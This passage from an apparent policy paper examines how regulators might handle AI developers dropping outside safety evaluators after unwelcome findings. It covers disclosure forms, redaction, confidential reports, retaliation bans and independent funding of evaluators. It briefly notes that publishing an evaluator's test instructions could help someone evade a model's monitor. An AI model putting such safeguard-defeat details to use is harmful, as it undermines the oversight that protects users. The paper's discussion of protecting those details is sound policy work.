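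For that reason, the objection is nearly decisive against applying the full rule only to voluntary work. It is much weaker where the law requires an evaluation, because the developer can't avoid disclosure by having no evaluator. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, which would be a natural place to begin. But that audit mainly checks whether a developer follows its framework. Many important disputes, like Wren's, are about what a model can do or whether a safeguard is strong enough. The assessments in the FRONTIER Act would cover these, though only at very large developers.

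Lawmakers can also discourage developers from going without an evaluator. The earlier text of the Illinois law requires a large developer to disclose, when it releases a new model, how far outside evaluators were involved. If the careless developer loses 2 in trust by admitting that there were none, inviting the evaluator is worth 7 in total against an expected loss of 6, so it sends the invitation after all. California's SB 813 uses a different, mild incentive. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's compliance with the recognised standards is relevant to the case but does not decide it.

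For voluntary work, a sensible compromise might be a short public notice that the engagement has ended, with a full report only to the regulator. This would reduce *D* but not remove it, because a developer may fear the regulator more than the public.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

An evaluator may know how a developer trains its models, or how to defeat a safeguard that millions of people depend on. Publishing Wren's test instructions could help someone evade the monitor. Even the 65% figure could be useful to an attacker, so the public notice in the example leaves it out.

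The Illinois text and the federal bill already address this problem. They let developers redact trade secrets and security information but require them to describe what kind of material they removed and why. Under the FRONTIER Act, if a state attorney general who receives the assessment reports, or certain federal officials, thought a redaction in them too broad, the Commerce Department would also have 30 days to review it and could look at the original.

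The drawback is that public notices might become as uninformative as many Item 4.01 filings. A fixed form could help. The developer would answer set questions instead of writing a paragraph. The form could ask whether the evaluator found that a safeguard fell short of a published standard, and whether the evaluator asked for more access. Yes-or-no answers would reveal little to an attacker, leave less room for stock phrases, and make false answers easier to identify.

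### Evaluators afraid of losing access

A former evaluator that wants more work from the developer, or from one of its rivals, could avoid trouble by writing that it had no disagreement. Auditors face the same temptation, but they have many more potential clients.

Making the letter compulsory helps a little, because an evaluator that has to answer the same questions after every engagement does not single out a developer by answering them. The AICPA used this reasoning in 1988 when it preferred notice of every auditor's departure to notice of only some. But an evaluator could still give a false or evasive answer, and only the developer would know.

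The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators a reason to put their objections on record. A licensed evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to keep risks at an acceptable level. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This threat resembles the loss of reputation in DeAngelo's theory, except that a regulator would impose it. It could also lead evaluators to fill their reports with excessive warnings to protect themselves.

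Evaluators' employees are another possible source of information. AB 1405 forbids registered AI auditors from retaliating against employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing. If an evaluator's leaders softened a letter to please a developer, an employee could object with some protection. None of these measures stops a developer from declining to invite an evaluator that has criticised another developer.

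### A confidential report instead

The simplest alternative is to disclose everything, but only to a regulator. The developer would lose less by disclosing a dispute, so it would have less reason to avoid evaluators, and nobody would have to argue over redactions. The regulator could also act on the report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas readers of a public notice could only complain or stop using the model.

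A confidential report can also arrive while the evaluator is still working. Reporting at that stage would cover some disputes that Item 304 misses, such as those in which an evaluator drops its objection to keep its access, provided it had already put the objection in writing.

The rule would work only if the regulator had staff who understood the tests and was willing to confront powerful companies. The public could not tell whether it was confronting them, because the bill would exempt these reports from freedom-of-information requests. It is also discouraging that auditors seldom use Section 10A, but that section has strict conditions, so a routine report every six months should work better. Adding a brief public notice would let outsiders ask the regulator what it had done, while revealing little confidential information.

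### A ban on dropping an evaluator over its findings

Lawmakers could forbid retaliation directly, much as European and British law forbids dismissing an auditor over a difference of opinion. A ban would fit the demand in the evaluators' open letter, but it would be hard to enforce. A developer can always say that it wanted fresh ideas or different skills, and with AI this will often be true, since a team that is good at testing for biological risks may be the wrong one to examine a monitoring system.

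A ban on dismissal also does little when the contract lasts two weeks. It would need a minimum term, such as three major models or two years, during which the developer could replace the evaluator only for a listed reason, such as a security breach. A fixed term would make it safer for the evaluator to report bad news early on, but less so near the end, when it hoped for renewal. It would also make an incompetent evaluator harder to remove, which is a real danger in a new field.

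The illustrative rule could support a ban by giving a court evidence, at least that there had been a disagreement and how soon afterward the evaluator had gone. Disclosure on its own has the advantage that nobody has to prove a motive.

### Letting someone else choose or pay

The remedies so far, including the Illinois audit and the federal assessments, let the developer choose its evaluator. Illinois also lets the developer pay for the audit, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The federal bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules for licensed evaluators to later regulations. Licensing, as in the FRONTIER Act, would exclude evaluators that could not show they were independent of the industry, but a developer could still pick the most lenient of those that qualified.

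If a public body assigned evaluators instead, a developer could not shop for a favorable one, and an evaluator would not have to please the developer to get more work. A weaker version would let the developer reject one or two candidates for stated reasons. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine. The federal bill already includes a fee on large developers to cover the cost of registering them, and a larger fee could pay for evaluations.

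Reformers proposed much the same for auditors in the 1980s, but it was not adopted. For AI the obstacles are partly practical. There are so few evaluators, and many are so specialised, that perhaps only two or three could answer a given question, so assigning one at random would achieve little. The assigning body could also make poor choices or come under political pressure, and a developer has a legitimate interest in who gets access to its most secure systems. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed evaluators, which would show whether assignment was becoming feasible.

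Separating payment from selection is easier to do now. A pooled fund could pay whichever qualified evaluator the developer chose, at a standard rate. The developer could then no longer use the fee to pressure the evaluator, but it would still control access, which unpaid evaluators already depend on. Of these alternatives, only independent assignment would remove the need for a rule about dropped evaluators. As long as developers choose their own evaluators, a regulator would need to know when a developer drops one after an unwelcome finding.
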